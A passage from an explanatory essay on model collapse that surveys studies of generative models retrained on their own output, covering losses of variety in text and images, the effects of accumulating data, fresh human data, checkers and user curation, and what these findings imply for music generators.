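Later models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as expected from the calculations above. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, such as the passage about jackrabbits. The original tails of the distribution therefore shrank while new tails, made up of errors, grew. To test whether repetition was the cause, the researchers reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because avoiding repetition forced the models into worse continuations,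 which the next generation learned.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary creative writing than its fame suggests. The team generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and so favours probable wording. This strongly biases the sample, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of retraining. On the other hand, the researchers used the best-performing model at each stage as the basis for the next, which probably made the decline look milder.

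Alemohammad's team at Rice University tested sampling bias directly in image generators, training each model from scratch. One series used StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and another used a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. The team measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the generated images as a whole differ from the real ones, so a lower score is better.

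| Loop | What later models train on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic, unbiased | Only generated images | Quality and variety both fall |
| Fully synthetic, biased | Only generated images, sampled for quality | Quality holds up, but variety falls faster |
| Fixed real data | The original images plus generated ones | The same declines, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real images plus generated ones | Results settle at a stable level |

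In the unbiased loop, faint cross-hatching on the first generation's faces became more prominent with each generation. The researchers suspect that StyleGAN2's design caused it. The digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model produced roughly one version of each.

The team called the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. Their definition is broader than Shumailov's because it covers any loop whose expected distance from the real distribution keeps growing, whether or not the output narrows. They concluded that a fixed set of real images can only delay the decline. But the face experiment with fixed data ran for only six generations, and later studies of accumulated data are more hopeful. In the fresh-data loop, modest amounts of synthetic data improved the results.

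### Which kinds of variety go first in text

Stories can lose variety in their wording while their subjects remain as varied as before. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured both kinds of variety over six generations of OPT-350M, a somewhat larger model from the same family as Shumailov's. They ran separate loops for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The story loop began with 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, and each later model trained only on the stories its predecessor wrote for the same prompts.

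They measured variety of phrasing by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct, variety of grammar by the average distance between sentences' grammatical trees, and variety of meaning by the average distance between numerical representations of what the sentences are about. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task and measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: phrasing | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
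| Stories: grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories: meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Abstracts: phrasing | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts: grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts: meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| News summaries: phrasing | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries: grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries: meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the most creative task, story writing, declines fastest. Their figures support this for grammar but not for phrasing. The stories lost more than half their grammatical variety from the first generation to the sixth. Their phrasing score fell by 26 points when the first model learned from human stories, but by fewer than 6 points over the next five generations, while the other two tasks lost about 19 points each. Most of the drop in the stories' phrasing score therefore came before any model had trained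 on machine-made text, which fits Thennal and Hatzel's finding that current models' stories are already very alike without a feedback loop.

Sampling settings may explain some of the difference between the tasks. The team used a temperature of 0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for news summaries, and restricted the choice of words more tightly for the last two. The tasks with the stronger sampling bias lost more of their phrasing during the loop, as the temperature calculation suggests they would. But the tasks also differ in subject, length and amount of data, so the comparison can't show whether the sampling settings were responsible.

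Variety of meaning was the most stable of the three, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because a story that jumps between unrelated subjects can score highly on it. Guo and colleagues report that the sentences in a text fitted together less and less well. The loop also exaggerated a harmless habit in the abstracts. Human-written abstracts in computational linguistics often end with a link to code or data, and after a few generations the models were filling theirs with one link after another.

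The researchers also tried to improve the story loop by discarding the 20% of stories that a grammar checker rated lowest, but this made the decline in variety much worse. Such a filter tends to remove inventive writing along with bad writing, so it is another form of sampling bias. Adding some new human-written stories at each generation helped only slightly.

How much quality or variety is lost in a loop also depends on the original human text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops of 20 generations with newer models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, mixing generated posts with human ones. They use "collapse" only for harmful changes, such as losses of quality or variety. In a loop of tweets, almost nothing changed when generated posts made up one-sixteenth of the new data. The losses grew as this share rose, then levelled off once it reached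 about half.

Kovač and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 800 smaller collections of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Collections with a wide vocabulary tended to lose more variety and quality, while those that were initially well written tended to lose less. The effects also stayed largely within each type of text, so training on many machine-made tweets might narrow a model's tweets with little effect on its encyclopaedia articles. They didn't test fiction or poetry, but if the pattern holds there, writing with an unusually rich vocabulary would be especially prone to these losses.

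### From new images to copies

Image models seem to lose variety differently from the model in the bell-curve calculation, whose whole range contracts. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, while the images' quality and variety deteriorate rapidly. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on up to 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They then trained each later model only on images generated by the previous one.

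The early models generated new pictures. After several generations, the models could only reproduce pictures from their training sets. To measure this change, the team found the distance $\kappa$ between each generated image $x$ and the most similar image $z$ in the training set $D_n$, then averaged over all the generated images $G_n$:

$$GS(n) = \frac{1}{|G_n|}\sum_{x \in G_n}\ \min_{z \in D_n}\ \kappa(x,z)$$

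The score is high when a model generalises, making images unlike those it was trained on, and low when it memorises them. It fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next, but more slowly when the loop started with more images. With only 1,024 starting images, even the first model memorised them.

Over the generations, the images gathered into many tight clusters that together still covered about the same area as before. Variance depends on the overall spread, so it changed little. But entropy fell, as estimated from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. Diffusion models tend to memorise small training sets, and a set of 32,768 tightly clustered images acts like a small one because many of the images are near-duplicates.

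The entropy of a training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the next model's generalisation score. Shi and colleagues also changed the entropy deliberately, by generating twice as many images as they needed and keeping a subset chosen to be as varied as possible. Models trained on this subset copied less, which makes a causal link more likely.

The researchers also ran a loop on handwritten digits with guidance, diffusion's counterpart to a low temperature. This time, the original images stayed available alongside the generated ones. Guidance made the digits clearer, but the examples of each digit soon became nearly identical. At the eighth generation, the guided digits still had a better FID than the unguided ones (66.2 versus 74.4, where lower is better). When the researchers also chose training images for variety, the FID improved to 22.4.

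Clusters are also a problem for anyone trying to monitor a loop from outside. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a test for language models that needs only their output. It converts each text to a vector, puts the vectors side by side in a matrix $M$, and calculates

$$\log\det(MM^{\mathsf T}) = \sum_j \log\lambda_j$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ (unrelated to the sampling bias above) reflects how much the texts vary in one direction. If they stop varying in that direction, the eigenvalue approaches zero and the total drops sharply. A user could therefore test a commercial model without access to its parameters. But the test measures overall spread, so it could miss texts that form tight clusters across the same area, as Shi's images did.

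Theory has begun to explain how long a diffusion model's mistakes last. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse a loop in which a share $\alpha$ of each training set is fresh human data. Mixing in this data reduces the gap between the model's distribution and the real one to $1-\alpha$ of its size. Their measure of distance squares the gap, so an error made $m$ generations ago keeps only this fraction of its original weight:

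$$(1-\alpha)^{2m}$$

With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations ago keeps 12% of its original weight, and with 50% it keeps about a millionth. But each generation also adds new errors. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if these errors never fall below some minimum, the model's distance from real data can't shrink to zero and stay there. The results require small errors at each step and at least some fresh data, so they don't cover models trained only on the previous generation's output.

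Their simulations also show that a loop can scatter a model's output instead of narrowing it. With 10% fresh data and an artificial distribution of five clusters, the samples grew more scattered over 20 generations. Shumailov's jackrabbits may be a similar case in text. How a model in a loop drifts from its source depends on the kinds of error it makes. Most developers sample for quality, which pushes strongly towards narrowing.

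### What this implies for music

No published experiment seems to have retrained a music or audio generator on its own output for several generations and measured the result. The calculations for rare styles and sampling bias apply to any medium, because they depend only on how often a feature occurs and how the developer samples. Music generators also share their two main designs, token prediction and diffusion, with most of the models in the experiments described above. A music generator retrained this way would therefore probably lose rare styles early, and lose them faster with low temperature or strong guidance. Flaws in its sound would probably build up, as the cross-hatching did on the faces.

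In a random sample the size of Muse's training set (116,489 songs), a style found in one song in 1,000 would appear about 116 times and would almost certainly be included. A style found in one song in 100,000 would have a 31% chance of being absent. So in one round of training at this scale, only very rare styles are at risk of being lost by chance. The settings and preference training that shaped Suno's output probably matter more, since they can make even a moderately rare style much rarer.

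Developers can use prompts to steer a training set away from the generator's usual output, for example by asking for accordion waltzes. Guo's and Shumailov's teams both prompted every generation with human text, which may have helped keep the subjects varied. A music developer could likewise prompt with human-written lyrics and descriptions, but a language model wrote Muse's lyrics.

The text and image results can't show how fast a music model trained on its own output would narrow, or what listeners would notice first. A song combines melody, harmony, rhythm, words, voice and production, and these could lose variety at different rates, as phrasing, grammar and meaning did in Guo's experiment. The model might keep producing songs on a wide range of subjects while their arrangements grew more alike, or the reverse.

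### Collapse as artistic material

Some artists have built self-consuming loops to see what the degradation looks like. The art historian Violaine Boutet de Monvel discusses several in *Model Collapse* (2026) and argues that engineers try to suppress noise in a medium, while artists try to bring it out and shape it. For *One and Infinite Chairs* (2023), Ègor Kraft gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a single chair on a white background" and repeatedly retrained it on its own pictures. After six cycles, the pictures showed only abstract, noisy shapes. The title refers to Joseph Kosuth's *One and Three Chairs* (1965), which shows a chair beside its photograph and its dictionary definition.

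Boutet de Monvel traces the idea back to video feedback, in which someone points a camera at the monitor showing its own picture. Broadcast engineers would normally treat the result as a fault, but Bernard Lodge used it in the 1963 opening titles of *Doctor Who*, where the swirling patterns suggested travel through space. Queen's 1975 film for "Bohemian Rhapsody" used it to multiply Freddie Mercury's image. The loop produced the patterns, but people decided when to start and stop it and which parts to show. Kraft's work relies on similar decisions, and also on viewers knowing that the pictures once showed a chair. It shows that a failed generator can make pictures worth exhibiting, but not that people who asked for a chair would want them.

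Grégory Chatonsky imagined such a loop in *Disnovation* (2022), before researchers had named model collapse. In the installation's story, technology billionaires have fled to Mars and uploaded their memories into AI systems. Their avatars go on talking for centuries, repeating the same phrases with less and less understanding, until they fall silent. Boutet de Monvel expects a real collapse to end in something closer to speaking in tongues than to silence, with words breaking into fragments that repeat without end.

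## When the training loop stays stable

In most of the loops that went wrong, each model learned only from its predecessor's output. In practice, developers tend to keep their existing data and add to it, so older recordings stay in the training set beside newer AI-made ones. Researchers call this accumulation, and it often keeps a loop stable, although it protects average accuracy better than it protects rare styles.

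### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared accumulation with replacement in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Suppose a model predicts listeners' ratings from $d$ features of a song, such as its tempo and loudness, and learns from $n$ rated songs. Ratings also vary for reasons that the features don't capture, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of this noise. Because of the noise, the model's weights come out slightly wrong. The model then produces new ratings for the same songs, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. Under replacement, the next model sees only the new ratings. Under accumulation, it also sees the original ratings and every set in between. If the features are unrelated and vary equally, the average squared error of the $k$th model is

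$$E_{replace} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times k, \qquad E_{accumulate} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

With 100 songs, ten features and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.11 in both cases. By the tenth model, it has grown to 1.12 under replacement but only to 0.17 under accumulation. The error under accumulation can't exceed 0.185, however long the loop runs, because the sum never passes $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645.

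Accumulation works because it dilutes the noise in each new set of ratings. The fifth set makes up a fifth of the pooled data, so its noise moves the weights only a fifth as far as it would alone. The error is proportional to the square of that movement, so the fifth set adds a twenty-fifth as much error as the first.

The size of the training set can't explain the whole difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop that discards old data but generates a larger set each time, so that the tenth model has as much data as it would under accumulation. The error still grows without limit over successive models, though slowly.

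| What each model trains on | Error of the tenth model (first model = 1) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's output, same amount each time | 10 | None |
| The previous model's output, more each time | 2.93 | None |
| Everything so far | 1.55 | 1.645 |

A developer might instead discard old AI output but keep some of the original human data in every training set. For this case, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derive an upper bound on the error. If $r$ is the human share of each training set, the part of the bound that comes from drift between generations is proportional to

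$$\frac{1-(1-r)^k}{r}$$

With 10% human data, this factor is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. As the human share approaches zero, the factor approaches $k$, which grows steadily, as it does under replacement. The result also requires that changing one work in the original collection has little effect on what later models produce.

Accumulation also preserves the spread of a feature. In the earlier tempo example, a loop with 100 songs per generation lost nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 generations. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Kazdan and colleagues for the same loop with accumulation, where the average variance settles at a fraction $\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})/(\pi/\sqrt{n})$ of the original. Here $n$ is the number of songs per generation, so with 100 songs the fraction is 98%.

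Gerstgrasser's team also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, the models got worse and worse at predicting held-out stories, and by the eighth generation one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. This shows that a loop can preserve the qualities of its original training data, but the experiment didn't test whether it stays close to human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.

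Their results for pictures of faces were less encouraging, because accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. A music model trained this way might similarly keep producing both ballads and dance tracks but stop using the accordion.

### How little new human work is enough

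In those loops, the human data never grew. In practice, training sets also gain new human works, mixed with AI works that aren't labelled as such. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for data that follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions.

The loop starts with a pool of real values, such as the tempos of human songs. In round $t$, a batch of $b_t$ new values joins the pool. Each is real with probability $r_t$, and otherwise comes from the most recent fitted curve. The developer then fits a new curve to the whole pool, which now holds $N_{t+1}$ values, without knowing which ones are real. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

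$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

The fraction $b_t/N_{t+1}$ is the new batch's share of the pool. Multiplying it by $r_t$ gives the expected share of the pool made up of real values added in that round. These shares must sum to infinity over infinitely many rounds.

When batches are equal in size, each new batch's share of the pool shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Any fixed proportion of real data then meets the condition, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. A proportion that falls to zero can also meet it if it falls slowly enough.

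| Real share of batch $t$ | At round 100 | At round 1,000,000 | Does the curve converge to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| $1/\ln(t+2)$ | 22% | 7% | Yes |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 10% | 0.1% | No |
| $1/t$ | 1% | 0.0001% | No |

The share of real data needed also depends on how fast the pool grows. If every batch doubles the pool, the newest batch always makes up half of it, and even a real-data share of $1/t$ is enough.

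If a loop fails the condition, its curve stays somewhat wrong forever, but the average squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first, all-real batch, however little real data comes later. Such a loop may even do better for a long time than one that meets the condition, since the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule supplies more real data than the fixed 1% until round 10,000. No developer will train that many generations, so the speed of improvement matters more in practice than the eventual error.

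That speed depends on whether most values in each new batch are real. If they are, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely human data. If less than half are real, the error falls only as $N^{-2r}$, where $r$ is the real share, so halving it takes 4 times as much data when 25% of each batch is real, 32 times as much at 10%, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 1%.

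Graphite estimates that nearly half of new English-language articles are written mainly by AI, which would put the web close to the point where learning starts to slow. The comparison is loose, because the articles come from many different models and the variety of human writing doesn't follow a bell curve.

Filtering becomes much more useful at the same point. Perfect detection improves accuracy by a limited factor while generated values are a minority, however large the pool becomes, but the benefit keeps growing with the pool once they are the majority. For a pool of about a million values, with 90 to 95% of new ones generated, the team calculated that removing the generated values would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

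Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pictures. When each batch included some real pictures, the results stayed better than the first model's, and more real pictures gave better results. But when the real share was small, improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. Without any real pictures, the results never improved but didn't get steadily worse.

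*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) supports the main finding with a more general result. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data and covers any generator that learns real data at a known rate. If a generator's error would fall as $t^{-p}$ with clean data, then in a loop with a fixed real share $r$ it falls at least as fast as $t^{-\min(p,\,r)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor when $p = r$. The loop converges to whatever human data it receives, so a generator that gets fresh recordings only from one label's pop catalogue will learn that catalogue, even if the loop is stable.

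Not every model needs to train on human data directly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. In its setting, a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, as long as its source draws only on stable data. Collapse reaches it only through a chain of training that starts from a model with no stable data to draw on. The song generator Muse trained only on Suno's songs, but Suno had trained on human recordings, so Muse still received information about human music indirectly.

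### Results that point the other way

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however much data its developer adds. They, too, study regression, but with a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follow a slightly different rule. The ordinary errors shrink as the training set grows, but an extra term remains:

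$$\zeta \approx p^2 m$$

Here $p$ is the synthetic share and $m$ measures the mismatch between the two rules. Because the share is squared, the lasting error at 1% is 1/10,000 of what it would be with purely synthetic data. At 5%, the reported share of AI images in Firefly's training data, it is 1/400, and at 50% it is 1/4. So even a small synthetic share leaves some lasting error, but it may be too small for anyone to notice.

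Turgeman and Tirer reach a different conclusion because their synthetic data improve along with the model, so the mismatch can shrink to zero, whereas Dohmatob's team holds the mismatch fixed. Each assumption fits part of the web. New AI text comes from better models, but a 2023 chatbot's errors on a web page stay in the training data for as long as developers keep using that page.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study loops that accumulate all their data but never receive new human works. They prove that the models stay close to the distribution of the original human works, even as the human share of the data approaches zero, if each generation adds enough data and the family of models is well behaved. In a well-behaved family, a model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, the data can reveal those changes, and no model gives zero probability to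 a work that another could produce.

Barzilai and Shamir then construct families that break these conditions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the original data. These examples disprove the claim that accumulation always works, but they don't show that real generators are in danger, since Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

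Selecting the output is a more practical threat. Qiao and colleagues let data accumulate but keep only the generated samples closest to a target. The variance then falls to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. The original data stay in the pool, but their share keeps shrinking as the selected samples cluster around the target. Qiao's team is thinking of hospitals and banks that may check synthetic records against their own limited data. A music company that kept only songs resembling its current hits would be selecting in the same way.

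### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "collapse" differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three require the model's error on real data to rise, whether by any amount, catastrophically, or without limit. Four are about the works: they lose all variety, their main types vanish or blend together, rare works disappear, or the model invents things unlike any real data. The last is about scaling, or how much a model gains from more data, an approach that *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had introduced to the subject.

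When Alemohammad and colleagues retrained a face generator on its own pictures plus the original photographs, its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as a failure because the generator had got worse, but Gerstgrasser's team read the same graph as a success because the error had stopped rising.

| Work | What counts as failure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit | Accumulation prevents it |
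| Turgeman and Tirer | Estimates don't converge to the truth | Enough fresh human data prevents it |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data stops helping | Any fixed synthetic share with a lasting mismatch causes it |
| Qiao and colleagues | Variance falls to zero | Biased selection causes it, even with accumulation |

These findings are compatible, because a loop can have a bounded error, stop benefiting from more data and lose its rarest styles at the same time.

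Averages over many runs can also mislead. In the tempo loop with replacement and the corrected variance, nearly every run settles at a single tempo, but a few extreme runs make the average squared distance from the original curve grow without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the chance that a single run ends up far from the truth, because nobody trains a large model thousands of times and averages the results.

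Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the alarming experiments make unrealistic assumptions about data and computing power. Existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, and developers have been using more data over time instead of a fixed amount. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. Developers have also been getting better at filtering data. Schaeffer's team therefore predicts that average error won't grow catastrophically but that models will lose some rare material, though the team doesn't know how much or how quickly. Two of its members also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the team isn't independent of the dispute.

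The argument for accumulation is weaker when computing power is limited. Under full accumulation, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. A developer without enough computing power for that may train on a fixed-size sample from the accumulated pool. In experiments, the error seems to level off with this approach, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it does. They also knew of no work linking accumulation to measures other than average error. This is a serious gap for music and fiction, since rare styles contribute little to the average.

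Model collapse can be reversed in Turgeman and Tirer's setting, although Xie and Hu's 2026 review still describes it as generally irreversible. A loop can go through any finite number of all-synthetic rounds and still converge once human data returns, because removing a finite number of terms from an infinite sum leaves it infinite. Recovery might take a very long time, though, and a developer who had kept the original works would do better to start again from them.

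### What a check adds to the loop

A developer can also check the generated works before training on them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 arithmetic questions and gets 400 right. If a new model trains on all the answers, 60% of its training data is wrong. If the developer first uses a calculator to remove the wrong answers, the new model trains on only the 400 correct ones. The calculator adds information the first model lacked, which is which of its answers were correct.

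*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to outperform its generator when the checker scored about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means making no mistakes.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a checker that accepts synthetic data close enough to its own estimate of the truth and rejects the rest. If the checker is reasonably accurate, this usually helps at first because it removes the model's larger errors. But over many rounds, the model converges to the checker's estimate, including its mistakes. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges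 to.

The early gains can be large. Yi's team trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The digits became sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. Since no new real digits entered the loop, the extra knowledge had to come from the checker that did the filtering.

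Programming and mathematics are well suited to this method. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. These checks aren't complete, since a program can pass weak tests and a valid proof can be uninteresting. But their results don't depend on whether the person running them likes the program or the proof.

### What could check a poem or a song

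Software can check some features of a creative work. It can count a sonnet's lines, test its rhymes, compare the words in a recording with the intended lyrics, and detect distorted audio or passages copied from another song. A training loop with these checks would probably produce fewer slurred words and malformed sonnets. But many dull songs would pass every check, and some good ones would fail, such as a song in which the singer slurs a line on purpose.

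It is harder to check whether a song is worth hearing. Yi and colleagues note that scoring images or open-ended text with a single number is inherently subjective. Their theory also assumes a correct answer, which lets them measure the checker's error. But if one listener loves accordion waltzes and another can't stand them, neither is mistaken. A loop that converges to the first listener's taste succeeds for that listener but not for the other.

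People can still supply information that a generator lacks. An editor may notice that a poem's last line repeats a cliché, or a dancer may notice that a waltz is impossible to dance to. Human choice is also a filter, so it can narrow a loop's output as much as any other kind of selection. An AI judge adds information only if it has learned something about the audience that the generator hasn't.

Checking works one at a time also can't protect variety. Each of 1,000 piano ballads might deserve to pass, but a training set containing only those ballads would have no accordion music. A developer could check the collection as a whole by comparing it with recent human music to see whether waltzes, odd metres and uncommon instruments appear about as often. Nobody would have to decide which songs are good, but the developer would need a trustworthy collection of new human music, and the check could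 preserve only the kinds of variety the developer thought to measure.

### Has contamination damaged commercial models?

None of these studies shows that AI-made training data has degraded a commercial model. To show that, someone would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the AI-made data and one without, and compare them. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power for this. Comparing successive releases isn't enough, because companies also change the architecture, the rest of the training data and the preference training between releases.

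The closest evidence comes from a Meta study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, in which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which rephrased web pages and wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

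| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No clear advantage |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

So a large share of synthetic text can help or harm a model, depending on what the text contains. Rephrased pages keep much of the original human content, which may explain why they did less damage than textbooks written from outlines. The study covered only one round of retraining and measured how well models predicted ordinary English text, not whether their stories became more alike. The developers also knew exactly which text was synthetic.

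These results count against the strongest popular claims. A 2023 *Scientific American* article, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, warned that even small amounts of AI-generated text would eventually be "poisonous" to a model trained on them. In Meta's experiments, models trained on one-third synthetic text often did better than those trained on web text alone. Commercial models have also kept improving as AI text has spread across the web. That makes severe damage unlikely, but the models might have improved faster with cleaner data, and they could be losing rare styles while their average performance rises.

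A yellow or orange cast in an image generator's pictures can have several causes. People often blame training on earlier AI pictures, and retraining can amplify a visual flaw, as the spreading cross-hatching on Alemohammad's generated faces showed. But the developer may have chosen many warmly lit photographs, or the people who rated pictures for preference training may have liked warm colours. The part of the system that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels may also shift the colours slightly.

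Repeatedly editing a picture can produce a colour cast that looks like model collapse, even though no model is being trained. If each edit makes the picture 2% more yellow, 20 edits make it nearly 50% more yellow. One test is to have a generator reproduce a picture, then reproduce each copy in turn. If the colour deepens, the generator has a bias, but the test doesn't show whether the bias came from AI pictures, human photographs or a software fault.

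## What happens when people choose which outputs survive

The user who kept the waltz version of "Night Ferry" rejected a piano ballad. If millions of users make such choices and the next generator trains only on the songs they keep, their taste enters the training data even if the developer never measures it. Such collections already exist for pictures. Midjourney offered users four versions of each picture and let them request a larger copy of the one they liked. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures.

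### How picking raises average appeal

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this loop leads. In their model, a generator offers $K$ works and a person keeps one. The reward $r(x)$ stands for how much people like work $x$, and a higher reward makes a work more likely to survive:

$$P(\text{keep } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

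For two works, this is the formula that developers use to fit reward models. If the next generator learns perfectly from the kept works, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\; E\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+S}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the total of $e^{r}$ for the $K-1$ rival works, and the expectation averages over random rivals from the same generator. The expectation exceeds 1 for works that people keep more often than chance would predict, but it can't exceed $K$, because at best a work wins every time it appears. As $K$ grows, the rule becomes simpler:

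$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Suppose half of a generator's songs are ballads, with a reward of 1, and half are waltzes, with a reward of 0. If users choose between two songs, a quarter of the pairs contain only ballads and half contain one of each. Users pick the ballad in 73% of the mixed pairs, so ballads' share of the kept songs is 25% plus 73% of 50%, or about 62%. Their share grows faster when users choose among more songs.

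| Songs per pick | Ballads after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| 4 | 68% | 82% | 91% |
| Very many | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Ferbach's team proves that the average of $e^{r(x)}$, a measure of appeal that gives extra weight to the best-liked works, rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{r(x)}\big)}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator can reach. The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as some works are better liked than others, and it stops only when every work has the reward $r_*$. In the long run, works with lower rewards disappear.

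Works that tie for the highest reward all survive, in their original proportions. But exact ties are unlikely, and works with a small lead still take over, only more slowly. If ballads led by 0.1 points, people would prefer them in 52.5% of pairs, but ballads would still reach 95% of the output in 30 rounds if people made each pick from a very large number of songs.

The theorem assumes that everyone shares one unchanging reward function, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the first generator sometimes produces outputs with rewards close to that limit. It also assumes perfect learning from unlimited data containing only the outputs people picked. Finite samples would add the random losses described earlier, even among styles that people like equally.

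The model also assumes that people compare works from the generator's whole range, whereas Suno's users compare two versions of the same request. Someone who asks for an accordion waltz will probably keep an accordion waltz whichever version they choose. These choices mostly narrow how a generator interprets a request, rather than the variety of requests. For example, a "ballad about a night ferry" might never come out as a waltz.

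When people make each pick from a very large number of works, $t$ rounds of the loop have the same effect as preference training with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore match a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weak penalty at which a one-point lead almost completely excludes a rival song. The developer needs neither a reward model nor access to the rejected works.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, using a program instead of people to choose the outputs. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever it was. The mix of ten subjects still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about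 some than others. Similarly, users who cared only about clean sound could make the accordion disappear from the music if a generator rendered it badly.

### Mixing in human-made work

If a share $h$ of each training set consists of human-made works that nobody has filtered in this way, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = h\,p_{human}(x) + (1-h)\,p_{picked}(x)$$

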